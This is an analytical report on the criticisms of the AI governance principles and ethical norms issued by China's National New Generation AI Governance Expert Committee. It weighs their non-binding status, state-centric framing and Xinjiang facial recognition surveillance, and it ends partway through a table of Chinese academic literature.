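# Criticisms of the AI principles of China's National Governance Expert Committee, and the replies

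## The committee and its two documents

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee is a small group of academics and company executives that advises the Chinese government on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. It works under the Ministry of Science and Technology, and its chair is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee is known mainly for the eight short principles for "responsible AI" that it published on 17 June 2019 (the 2019 Principles) and the longer set of ethical norms, in 25 articles, that it published on 25 September 2021 (the 2021 Norms). Both are soft law, meaning that they aim to steer conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own.

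Critics say that the two texts are vague and non-binding, put the state's interests first, and help justify AI-enabled surveillance. Defenders answer that soft rules suit a technology that changes this quickly, and that the committee was announcing that binding rules would follow.

### The 2017 plan

The committee grew out of an industrial strategy. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan also called for the first ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI "in some areas" by 2020. China was to have an initial system of AI laws, norms and policies by 2025, along with the capacity to assess and control AI security,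 and a more complete system by 2030.

The State Council listed this work first among the plan's "guarantee measures", ahead of tax incentives, technical standards and worker training, under a heading about norms "that promote the development of AI". It called for research on civil and criminal liability and on privacy, a system for tracing who is accountable, and a code of conduct for the design of AI products. So the norms were meant from the start to help the industry grow as well as to restrain it. The State Council wrote in the same plan that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and would play an irreplaceable part in maintaining social stability. Critics of the committee's work tend to interpret its principles in light of that passage.

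The Promotion Office, inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, was to carry out the plan. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the office as a group of representatives from 15 ministries and commissions that began work in November 2017. According to the committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Chinese announcement and text of the Principles, the Promotion Office created the governance committee. English-language accounts usually credit the ministry, which makes little difference because the office is part of it.

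The accounts differ slightly on the date, but the difference does not affect the later dispute. Xue gave it as March 2019, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Liu gave it as February in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN.

### What kind of body it is

Xue described the committee's job as researching policy recommendations for AI governance and finding areas for international cooperation, which is advisory work. Neither Xue's account nor the two texts give the committee power to license, inspect or fine anyone. Its formal authority seems to go no further than Article 23 of the 2021 Norms, under which it explains the norms and guides their implementation. Liu's description of it as "the AI branch of the Chinese government" is therefore too strong.

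The committee is also not independent of the science ministry. In May 2019 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, announced that it was drafting principles, and in 2021 the ministry published the Norms on its website. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, names the ministry as the issuer of the 2019 Principles and calls them the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then.

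The same report counts seven members, two of them executives of the e-commerce company JD.com and of Megvii, a facial recognition company that has itself drawn criticism over surveillance. The ministry does not seem to have put an official membership list online, so the best check is the list of names that New America printed on the day the Principles came out. It agrees with the MERICS count:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chair)
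- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com
- Yin Qi, Megvii

A biography of Gao on the bookseller Donner's website calls Gao "one of the eight members", which differs from the count given elsewhere. Someone may have joined later, or the biography may be wrong; a bookseller's page is weak evidence either way. The listed affiliations are also out of date. Zhou was director of the Shanghai AI Lab by July 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Who they are* (2025), and it is unclear whether Zhou still sits on the committee.

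Some accounts leave out the companies. Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, a report for the state-run China Daily, described the members as experts from universities and research institutions. The omission matters a little because the presence of two companies can suggest either that the drafters knew the technology and could win industry's cooperation, or that they were writing rules for themselves.

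Xue has chaired the committee throughout. An introduction to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), the translation of a speech that a Tsinghua institute published on 30 July 2026, still describes Xue as its chair. Xue also holds other advisory posts close to government, as a counsellor of the State Council and, from 2017, as one of 27 members of a separate committee that advises on major state projects in AI. Xue has therefore advised on both advancing AI and governing it.

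### The eight principles of 2019

The committee made the Principles its main task for 2019. By its own account, it collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted several parties. New America adds that the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. Others in China were writing similar documents at the time. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with state backing, released its "Beijing AI Principles" on 28 May 2019, and three days later an industry alliance put out a draft pledge on self-discipline.

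The committee's text is short, about two pages in Chinese, and it addresses "various parties related to AI development". In outline, the eight principles are these:

1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve the common well-being of humanity and conform to human values, on the premise of safeguarding the security of society and respecting people's rights.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products, and protect the interests of those affected.
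3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should be green, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups adapt, without data or platform monopolies.
4. Respect for privacy: individuals have a right to know and to choose, and should be able to withdraw permission to use their data.
5. Security and controllability: systems should become more transparent, explainable and reliable, and by degrees open to audit.
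6. Shared responsibility: developers and users should obey the law and ethical standards, accept accountability and warn people of risks.
7. Open collaboration: countries should work towards a common framework, with "full respect" for each one's own principles and practices.
8. Agile governance: regulators should find and resolve risks as they arise, while innovation goes on, and should study the dangers of more advanced AI.

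The last of these, agile governance, is the defenders' main term. It means regulating in quick, partial and revisable steps in cooperation with companies, instead of by one comprehensive law. Committee members expressed similar views when the text came out. Li Renhan told Zhang that regulation should steer AI in the right direction and "leave room for exploration and growth". Zeng Yi said that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term social effects of what they build, and that educating developers and the public was the key to putting the Principles into practice. Neither mentioned penalties, at least in Zhang's report.

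The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (the system does not fail) and security (nobody attacks it, or society stays stable), so New America translates it as "safe/secure". The English text of the first principle uses "human rights", but the Chinese term is *renlei quanyi*, which is closer to "the rights and interests of human beings". The usual Chinese term for human rights, *renquan*, does not appear in the 2019 text but does appear in the 2021 Norms.

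### The norms of 2021

Two years later the committee issued the more detailed Norms, which it presented as a way to implement the 2017 plan and refine the 2019 Principles. In the accompanying notice, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), China's Ministry of Science and Technology described the purpose of the Norms as "ethical guidance" for people and organisations that work with AI.

Six basic requirements apply to every AI activity: to advance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve ethical literacy. Much of this repeats the 2019 principles, but some of it is more specific. People should be able to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. Humans always bear the final responsibility. Under the requirement on ethical literacy, people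 should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks.

Then come 18 specific requirements, which the committee sorted by four kinds of activity. The full text in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), part of a database of AI laws and policies, gives the following scheme:

| Activity | What it covers | Specific requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Strategic planning, making policies, laws and technical standards, allocating resources, supervision | Agile governance, setting an example, correct use of power, risk prevention, openness (Articles 5–9) |
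| Research and development | Scientific research, development of technology and products | Self-discipline, data quality, security and transparency, avoiding bias (Articles 10–13) |
| Supply | Production, operation and sale of AI products and services | Market rules, quality control, users' rights, emergency plans (Articles 14–17) |
| Use | Buying, consuming and operating AI products and services | Well-intentioned use, avoiding misuse, no illegal or malicious use, reporting of flaws, skill (Articles 18–22) |

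The "management" row is about making policy and law, which is mostly the work of government, and has little to do with running a company. So at least some of the 18 requirements concern officials.

AGORA labels the Norms as proposed but not yet enacted, which seems to conflict with Article 25, which says they took effect on the day of publication. AGORA may have used this label because such a text doesn't fit easily into a database of laws. The Norms have a start date and an official interpreter, but CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that they state no means of enforcement. Article 24 invites government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific norms.

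### Who writes the binding rules, and what the critics would have to show

Two other bodies matter later in this report. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes binding rules for the internet, including for AI services that reach the public online. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial policy and standards. In December 2024 it set up a 41-member committee on AI standards with members from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). It was also one of the ten departments behind the trial measures on AI ethics review of April 2026 (the 2026 Measures), which Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced.

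Critics often run three objections to the committee's work together, although different facts bear on each.

One criticism is that the documents are not binding. This can be checked partly from the texts, by looking at how firm the verbs are, whom each article addresses, and what follows a breach. But the defence is that soft principles came first and law followed, so the most important evidence is the record of rules up to 2026. A resemblance between a principle and a later regulation would not be enough, because the regulators might have written the same rule without the committee. Stronger evidence would be a binding rule that cites the committee's texts or adopts its categories or wording.

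The complaint that the documents are state-centric combines two separate complaints. One is that they rank the state's security, stability and control above individual rights, and the other is that they leave the state's own conduct unconstrained. A text could do either without the other. MERICS argues both. It says that the leadership treats national security and stability as the highest collective goods, and that ethical questions start from the interests of a collective for which the party-state claims to be the only legitimate voice. (The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, taken as one system of rule.) MERICS adds that the data protection rules emerging in 2021 restricted companies but left the government with "nearly unrestrained power" to collect and use citizens' data for public security and law enforcement. Readers could test the first complaint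 by examining how the texts and the later laws settle conflicts between public security and individual rights. They could test the second by looking for limits on officials, and then for a case in which somebody enforced such a limit against a public agency. Penalties alone would not answer either complaint, since a statute with heavy fines can also put the state first.

Ethics washing means publishing ethical commitments to improve a reputation or avoid regulation, without changing conduct. The wording of the Principles is of little help in detecting it, because a sincere text and a cynical one can read the same. Dou (2020), in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, reported for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai Global that Xue said in June 2020 that more AI companies had released internal policies based on the Principles. Xue also said that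 companies still needed to collect less user data and protect it better. The internal policies are some evidence that the Principles had an effect, but they are also documents and don't show that conduct changed. Better evidence would be what companies and public agencies built, bought and sold after June 2019, and whether any of them gave up a product or a contract on ethical grounds. Motive is harder to establish, because a company that carries on as before may have meant to deceive, or may have signed up in good faith and then found the business too profitable to give up.

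## What the wording requires, and of whom

Anyone can check whether the committee's texts are vague by asking, for each clause, who has to do what and what happens if they don't.

### The Principles of 2019

The committee addressed the 2019 Principles to "various parties" and never defined the phrase. It presumably covers ministries, companies, laboratories and perhaps ordinary users, but the committee rarely gave a particular duty to any one of them. DigiChina's English translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), usually uses the verb "should". That may sound a little softer than the original, since Chinese legislators use a closely related verb for legal duties. But neither verb creates a legal duty unless the text has legal force, which an advisory committee cannot give its own work.

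Many of the sentences do not have a person or an organisation as their subject. Under the fifth principle, "AI systems" should become more transparent and "gradually achieve" auditability and traceability. A system cannot owe anyone a duty, and the committee set no date, so a company whose product was impossible to audit in 2019, and still is, could claim to be making gradual progress. In the privacy principle, the committee called for boundaries and standards on the handling of personal data without indicating who should set them. In the sixth, it called for an accountability mechanism to sort out the responsibilities of developers, users and beneficiaries, but did not name anyone to build it. Chinese official prose often drops the subject of a sentence, so some of this is ordinary style, but a reader still can't tell whether the job falls to a ministry, to each company or to the committee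 itself.

In the same principle, the committee did name the people it meant, saying that developers, users and other interested parties should "strictly abide by" laws, regulations, ethics and standards. The laws and regulations already bound them, so the committee used its firmest wording for the requirement that added least to their obligations.

Some of the wording is specific enough to compare with what a company does. The privacy principle includes the rights to know, to choose and to withdraw permission.

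### The Norms of 2021

The committee used firmer wording two years later, in the 2021 Norms. Under Article 16, suppliers should clearly tell users that a product contains AI and give them a simple way to switch the AI off. Article 15 bars the sale of products that fall below quality standards, and Article 20 strictly forbids uses that endanger national security or public safety. Some of these bans cover conduct that is already illegal, whereas the off switch is a concrete feature that companies can build.

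Article 3 includes a right to stop an AI system at any time, which seems to be the boldest provision. CSET's translation says "terminate" where the version in AGORA says "suspend", and the difference would matter to anyone who had to comply. It is also unclear who holds the right. If every user does, one customer could shut down a chatbot for everyone else, but if only the operator does, the public gains nothing from it. The committee probably meant something in between, but a company would have to ask who can use the right.

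Article 7 is relevant to the complaint that the committee did not address the state's own conduct. It is one of the articles on "management activities", which are mostly the work of government. People who do this work should define the limits of their powers and respect the privacy, freedom and dignity of those affected, and they may not use power improperly to infringe anyone's legal rights. AGORA's editors state that the Norms apply mainly to the private sector. That fairly describes most of the articles, but the text of Article 7 also covers officials. It is unclear what a citizen could do with Article 7, because the committee did not define "improper" or name an office to hear complaints.

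The last three articles set out who may add to the text. The committee interprets the Norms, which are open to revision "in due course". Article 24 invites more specific norms but does not promise that binding rules will follow. Its verb is "may", so a ministry that wrote nothing would not be in breach.

The full text confirms CSET's observation that the Norms provide for no enforcement or punishment. Under Article 3, people should not evade investigations into their responsibility, but the committee appointed nobody to investigate.

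Angshuman Kaushik, an AI policy researcher, made a harsher criticism. Kaushik (2021), in *AI Ethics*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, called the Norms "very loosely drafted" and thought the committee had issued them hurriedly and without revision. Part of this criticism concerns a bad translation. Kaushik mocked a call for "inclusiveness and inclusiveness", which CSET translates as "inclusivity and tolerance", and an instruction to officials to "rush for quick success", which AGORA's version gives as "do not rush". By its own account, the committee produced the Norms through investigation, drafting and consultation.

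Other criticisms still apply with a better translation. Kaushik asked what "harmony" between humans and machines would require of an engineer, and how the privacy clauses would fit with the Personal Information Protection Law, which China had just passed. Kaushik also predicted that companies would find the rights to refuse, leave and stop an AI system "extremely burdensome". This prediction is in tension with the charge of vagueness, because a clause can burden companies only if it requires something of them.

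### A visitor to a wildlife park

A dispute in Hangzhou gives some idea of how much the texts would have helped a person with a grievance. In April 2019 Guo Bing, who teaches law at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, paid 1,360 yuan for a two-person annual pass to a wildlife park. The park took photographs and fingerprints, and pass holders entered by fingerprint. In July, a month after the committee published the 2019 Principles, the park texted pass holders about registering their faces. In October it shut down the fingerprint gates and told anyone who had not registered that they could not enter normally. Guo sued on 28 October. This chronology comes from *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* (2022), a critical study by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, of the judgments in what became known as China's first facial recognition case.

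The judges treated the matter as a broken contract. According to China Justice Observer's *Guo Bing v Hangzhou Wildlife World* (2020), the first judgment found that the park had changed the terms without Guo's agreement while the pass was still running. Lao reports that the trial and appeal courts both relied first on the General Provisions of the Civil Law and the Contract Law. They also cited the consumer protection law, but did not apply the Cybersecurity Law, which Guo had invoked. They added a general test that collection of personal data must be lawful, justified and necessary, and that the person must consent. Lao's study does not mention the 2019 Principles among the grounds of either judgment.

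In November 2020 the trial court awarded Guo 678 yuan for the lost value of the pass and 360 yuan for travel, about $158 in all, and ordered the park to delete the facial data, including the photographs. On 9 April 2021 the appeal court upheld the ruling and also ordered the park to delete the fingerprints. According to China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021), it did so because the park no longer used fingerprint entry and so had no ground for keeping them. The provincial high court then refused a retrial.

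Guo had wanted more. Both courts declined to declare the park's notices void, and the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported that the final court did not examine whether the park could keep turning away customers who refused face scans. *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*, published by Sixth Tone, quotes Guo calling a verdict limited to deletion "basically a waste of paper". A Sixth Tone reporter visited the park that April, posing as a customer. An employee first said that annual pass holders had to use the face scanner, but relented when the reporter asked for an alternative. Lao objects that the judges accepted quicker entry as proof of necessity, a test that almost any face scanner would pass, and that they let the park carry out the deletion without an outside witness.

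If Guo had had only the 2019 Principles, Guo could have cited the right to know, and the park could have replied that it had sent a text message. To a claim based on the right to choose, the park could have answered, as the judges did, that visitors were free to buy single tickets, although at 220 yuan each these are a poor substitute for someone who visits often. The Principles contain no test for deciding between the two sides, and they provide no tribunal, compensation or deletion order. The 2021 Norms would have suited the case better, since Article 19 calls for respect for people's right not to use AI products, but they appeared more than five months after the final judgment and also offer no remedy.

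So the critics are right on the narrow point that what Guo won came from ordinary law and the committee contributed nothing to it. But ordinary law did not give much. Guo had first hoped that prosecutors would bring a public interest suit, but a friend in a prosecutor's office replied that they would need a very solid legal basis, which scarcely existed in 2019.

### Were other countries' principles any different?

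Hardly anyone else's AI principles were binding at the time. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), published eleven days after the 2019 Principles, surveyed initiatives in China, Europe, India, the United States and Australia. It found that the Chinese initiatives lacked legal enforceability, "like the AI ethics/governance guidelines elsewhere". The one exception it named was an American executive order of February 2019, which gives directions to federal agencies and is not a detailed set of ethical rules. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, had just released non-binding AI principles. In June 2019 ministers of the G20, which includes China, agreed on a non-binding set derived from them.

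This is a good answer to anyone who singles out China, but it doesn't make the Chinese texts any stronger. Daly and colleagues see the lack of legal force as a problem everywhere that invites ethics washing. The other laws in force also matter. The European Union's data protection regulation had applied since 2018, and Lao notes that it prohibits processing biometric data in principle, with exceptions. A visitor to a European park could have cited a specific law without relying on any ethics guideline, whereas Guo had to argue mainly from a contract. MERICS concludes that the gap between principle and practice is "not unique to China" but is especially wide there, chiefly because of the party-state's own plans for AI.

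There is also reason to doubt that principles achieve much on their own, whoever writes them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published such statements, many of them close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Principles work tolerably well in medicine, Mittelstadt argues, because of what surrounds them:

- **Shared aims.** Doctors have a common aim in the patient's health and a formal duty to act in the patient's interest. AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
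- **A professional history.** Medicine has long-standing accounts of what a good doctor does, which the profession has revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such common tradition.
- **Ways to turn principles into practice.** Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents translate a word like "autonomy" into rules for the ward. AI has few methods that anyone has proved outside universities.
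- **Accountability.** Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a board can take away the doctor's licence. A software engineer whom a professional association expels can carry on working.

Mittelstadt also cites research on codes of conduct. A meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This finding counts against the committee's texts, which rely heavily on "self-discipline".

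A text from a Chinese ministry's committee may, however, carry more weight than one from an engineers' association. The state has other ways to show displeasure. In April 2018, for example, the news app Toutiao temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores because of its content. A company might follow a non-binding text out of prudence, but it would then be complying because of the state's power over it, and would have to guess which of the committee's many requests officials cared about.

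### Xue Lan's defence, and its limits

Xue defended the soft approach on the ground of speed in Kaiser Kuo's podcast interview *Agile Governance* (June 2026). Regulators normally study a problem thoroughly, try to leave no gaps, consult experts and those affected on the draft, and only then issue a rule. With AI, Xue said, the technology has changed by the time they finish. New frontier models now arrive every few months or even weeks, and AI reaches into nearly every part of life, whereas biotechnology touches only certain sectors.

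Xue concludes that regulators must change their mindset. They must move fast and give up on being comprehensive or accurate about everything, and they must stop seeing the companies they regulate as enemies in a game of cat and mouse. Xue still wants to achieve "the function of governance", by quicker and less formal means, so this isn't an argument for leaving companies alone.

In his July 2026 speech, Xue went further, saying that AI needs rules on liability, auditing, certification and continuous oversight so that values such as fairness and transparency become "measurable and enforceable technical requirements rather than slogans". Few of the committee's critics would disagree. By that standard, the 2019 Principles were at best a first step, and whether the next steps followed depends on the later rules.

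The argument from speed is sound, and Guo's trouble finding a law that fitted face scanners in 2019 illustrates it. But it supports rules that are short, partial and easy to amend, and such rules can still carry fines. Chinese regulators have also made binding rules quickly. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and, with six other bodies, issued binding ones within three months. The Hangzhou judges did not need an AI rule to find that the park had broken its contract.

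Xue's point about enemies gives a better reason for holding back on penalties. Companies know their systems far better than any official does, and they may hide faults from a regulator who punishes every one. Until people know what good practice looks like, fines could also fall on those who did their best. This supports mild treatment of a company that reports its own mistakes, but gives much less support for mild treatment of one that ignores a clear request, such as the one for an off switch.

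The legal scholar Angela Zhang doubts that the Chinese state can be a neutral partner. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she describes the government as the industry's policymaker, investor, data supplier and customer, and argues that these roles leave it with little commitment to strict regulation. In her view, even the binding rules largely signal support for growth and offer the public little protection. Two weeks after the generative AI rules took effect, 11 companies had licences to launch their services. Zhang also wrote that nobody had yet used the recent AI laws to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an infringement, and that local requirements for ethics review often seemed to be superficial formalities.

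Angela Zhang grants that leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but sees several dangers in it. The generative AI rules don't cover systems that companies use internally or sell to other businesses. By January 2024 Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, and only about 40 had approval. The security assessments focus on controlling information and neglect other kinds of safety. Officials the leadership has mobilised to promote an industry may also be slow to report problems, and by the time the government reacts, the damage may be very hard to undo. Angela Zhang cites the handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage and the crackdown on property as precedents. None of these involved AI, so the warning about AI accidents is a forecast based on analogy. It also dates from early 2024, two years before the 2026 Measures.

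The record on technology companies is more relevant. Between 2020 and 2022 Chinese regulators cracked down on the country's large internet companies so quickly that, in Angela Zhang's account, they unnerved investors and deterred new entrants. The crackdown was fast, but it was hardly the partnership that Xue describes. Companies might have found modest penalties under published rules easier to accept.

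## Surveillance practice and the charge of ethics washing

When the committee asked developers in June 2019 to remove bias from data, algorithms and products, police in China were already using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who live mainly in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Angela Daly, lead author of the survey of AI principles discussed above, contrasted the request with the police practice in *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019), a chapter in GISWatch's international collection on AI and human rights. Daly concluded that the way state bodies, companies and academics were developing and using the technology "would seem not to comply" with the principle of fairness and justice. (Daly numbers it third, but it is the second of the eight.) Daly also thought the mismatch suggested that ethics washing happens outside the West too.

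### Facial recognition in Xinjiang

Daly took most of the evidence from journalists and other scholars. The railway station in Urumqi, the regional capital, had fully automated face-scanning gates in 2016. Hikvision, a camera maker, won contracts worth more than $290 million for surveillance equipment in the region. CloudWalk, a facial recognition company, advertised software that it claimed could recognise "sensitive" groups of people.

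In May 2019, the New York Times described a database from a company called SenseNets that held facial recognition records and identity card scans for about 2.5 million people, mostly in Urumqi, a city of about 3.5 million. Daly, who relied on the article, does not say who showed the database to the reporters. If most of the people in it did live in Urumqi, the database covered at least a third of the city. That is mass collection, although the number alone doesn't prove that anyone sorted the faces by ethnicity.

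Daly also cites research by James Leibold, who found that the systems in Xinjiang did not always work together and that the equipment decayed in the dry climate. So the surveillance was probably less seamless than officials wanted.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) offers more direct evidence. It studies the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that gathers data on people in Xinjiang and flags those it rates as a threat. In early 2018 the organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officers use with the system, dated 20 November 2017. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered the app to see what data officers had to enter and what tasks they received. The researchers showed screenshots to a person who knew the app and recognised it. They also matched its digital certificate with that of another app from the same developer,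 a company that was wholly owned by a state-owned military contractor when it built the police app.

The researchers had no password, so they never logged in or connected to the police servers, and they could rebuild only some of the screens. They could see what officers were supposed to record and investigate, but not how often the system flagged people or how accurate it was.

Officers recorded details as small as the colour of a person's car. Grounds for suspicion included using more electricity than "normal", often avoiding the front door, and using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. According to Human Rights Watch, police detained some of the people the system flagged and sent them to political education camps.

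Most of the criteria did not mention ethnicity or religion, and the system seems to have collected data on everyone in the region. The app therefore conflicts more clearly with the committee's privacy principle than with its fairness principle. It did not require officers to explain why they were collecting the data, let alone obtain consent. It's less clear how much of this surveillance used AI. MERICS notes that not all the surveillance in Xinjiang involves advanced technology, and that people still decide whom to designate as a terrorist.

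Police and companies had built all of this before the committee published anything, so it cannot show that they broke a promise. Whether they stopped afterwards matters more, and the signs are that they did not. In December 2020 *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*, a report by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, counted a dozen police departments that used software to detect whether a face was Uyghur. Hikvision had reportedly phased out its minority-identification option in 2018, but IPVM still named it among the companies offering the feature. MERICS added in 2021 that several surveillance projects across China required Uyghur detection. These findings all date from 2021 or earlier, so they can't establish what Chinese police use in 2026.

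### Megvii, the company with a seat on the committee

Megvii is the most awkward case for the committee, because Yin Qi, a committee member, was a Megvii executive. The company has faced several accusations, some stronger than others.

Human Rights Watch has withdrawn one of these claims, which concerned the company Megvii. It first reported that the Xinjiang police app used Face++, Megvii's facial recognition service, to check identities. Megvii denied any relationship with the police system, and later said that its access logs showed no active use of the account in the app's code. According to Human Rights Watch's *Corrections*, the organisation then confirmed that the Face++ code was inoperable, removed the company's name from its recommendations, and wrote that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in that version of the app.

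The accusation about Uyghur alarms is much better founded. IPVM found a test report, dated 8 January 2018, on the European website of the telecommunications company Huawei. Huawei had marked the report confidential, but anyone could find it through Google. Huawei had supplied the servers, cameras and cloud platform for the test, and Megvii had supplied the facial recognition software. One of the "basic functions" that Huawei verified was a "Uyghur alert". Megvii's software passed that test and another of whether it could determine ethnicity.

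Huawei deleted the document soon after IPVM asked about it. Both companies acknowledged that it was real, according to a Washington Post extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Huawei called it "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii replied that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. Its reply is hard to reconcile with a function called "Uyghur alert", unless Megvii meant that someone else had specified the function, which it did not say. The document does not name any place where police used the software, and the test took place 17 months before the Principles came out. It shows that Megvii's software had this capability in 2018, but not that Megvii sold it or kept it after Yin joined the committee.

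The US government acted before this document came to light. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Megvii, seven other companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang under export restrictions on 9 October 2019. American suppliers now needed a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and officials would refuse by default for most goods. The stated reason was that the 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe", well below the standard for a criminal conviction, and the notice gives no separate evidence for each company.

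Megvii said that there were "no grounds" for the listing. Elegant (2019), in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist*, reported the company's statement that about 1% of its 2018 revenue came from projects in Xinjiang, and none in the first half of 2019. Megvii also said that it required clients not to weaponise its technology or use it illegally, according to another extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The revenue figures are a fair answer to the view that Megvii depended on Xinjiang for revenue. They are a weaker answer on ethnic profiling, since police elsewhere in China also bought software that detects Uyghurs. The ban on illegal use also does little to restrain police clients.

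Megvii went further than most Chinese companies by setting up an ethics committee. According to MERICS, the committee makes recommendations to the board based on internal investigations and a whistleblowing procedure. In the prospectus for a planned listing in Hong Kong, Megvii named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the chief innovation officer of Schneider Electric, as a member. Lagarrigue told IPVM that this was incorrect. Megvii had approached Lagarrigue in mid-2019, and Lagarrigue declined later that year, before the committee had met.

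Megvii filed for the listing in late August 2019, so it may have printed the name while still waiting for an answer. That would be careless, though not necessarily dishonest. Investors would still have read that a senior outsider was providing oversight when that person was not. On its *Responsible AI* web page, Megvii professes a commitment to "promoting the use of AI for good". MERICS could not establish whether the ethics committee had changed anything.

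### Why the leadership sees no contradiction

Rebecca Arcesati's study for MERICS starts from official vocabulary to explain how the fairness principle and the Uyghur alarm can coexist, a combination that looks like hypocrisy to an outside reader. On this reading, the reference to "human rights" in the Principles does not endorse liberal democratic values. "Societal security" means keeping society stable by putting collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, ahead of individual freedoms. "Harmony" between humans and machines may signal an intention to prepare people for more monitoring when read with the 2017 plan's call for "public opinion guidance".

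The reading of "societal security" is the most convincing of these, because it matches how the party-state behaves. The point about "human rights" is partly about a translator's choice, since the usual Chinese term does not appear in the 2019 text. The reading of "harmony" is more speculative, and MERICS itself qualifies it with "may". Zeng Yi, a member of the committee, explains the word in philosophical terms. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, traces the idea of harmonious symbiosis to traditional Chinese thought, and quotes Zeng's objection that purely human-centred principles are short-sighted because AI might one day become conscious. When Zeng proposed the idea for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, some governments' representatives would not accept the word "harmony", and the drafters settled on "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The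 word can still be used to justify censorship, but its presence alone is poor evidence of that purpose.

MERICS argues that ranking security first lets the leadership use AI against people it regards as a terrorist threat while also trying to stop AI from harming the majority. The two are consistent because the leadership regards both as protecting the collective.

Officials may well see the matter this way, but that doesn't answer the objection. The committee made no exception to the fairness principle for minorities under suspicion. China's constitution guarantees the equality of all its nationalities, as Daly points out, although citizens cannot enforce that guarantee in court unless a civil law repeats it. Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours the police system treated as suspicious had no clear connection with terrorism. Even officials who fully accept the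 party's ranking of values could have trouble explaining how a person's electricity use affects national security.

### Pressure from the public and from scholars

The same MERICS study considers some of the concern about AI ethics in China genuine, and warns against treating Chinese AI ethics as only a front. It describes a debate among companies, academics and the public, within limits that the party-state sets. In 2018 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, met fierce opposition online after he said that Chinese people were more willing to trade privacy for convenience. In a 2019 survey, more than 70% of respondents worried about privacy as facial recognition spread. That August, users of the face-swapping app ZAO protested almost at once about its handling of their data. Regulators ordered its parent company to correct the problem, and soon issued rules on labelling such content.

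In each of these cases, the public complained about a company. MERICS found no comparable success against the police, and it doubted that the privacy law then in draft would change this. The law would cover government bodies, but officials could always invoke national security or the public interest.

The facial recognition rules of 2025 follow the same pattern. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued them jointly, and they took effect on 1 June that year. A business may not make a face scan the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and it must offer a reasonable alternative to anyone who refuses. Guo Bing could have used that clause against the wildlife park. The rules also ban facial recognition devices in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. But they permit the devices in public places where public security requires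 them, provided that a sign gives notice. That condition hardly restricts the police, who would cite public security anyway and whose own ministry helped to write it.

Academic writing on AI ethics in China has a similar gap. Zhu searched the main Chinese journal database for articles on "AI ethics" published from 2011 to 2020 in journals in the country's leading social science index. The search returned 328 results, nearly all from 2019 and 2020. Zhu removed the irrelevant ones, read the remaining 262 line by line, and coded the issues, examples and remedies in each.

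| What the 262 articles discuss | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 |
| Equality | 95 |
| Threats to human agency | 88 |
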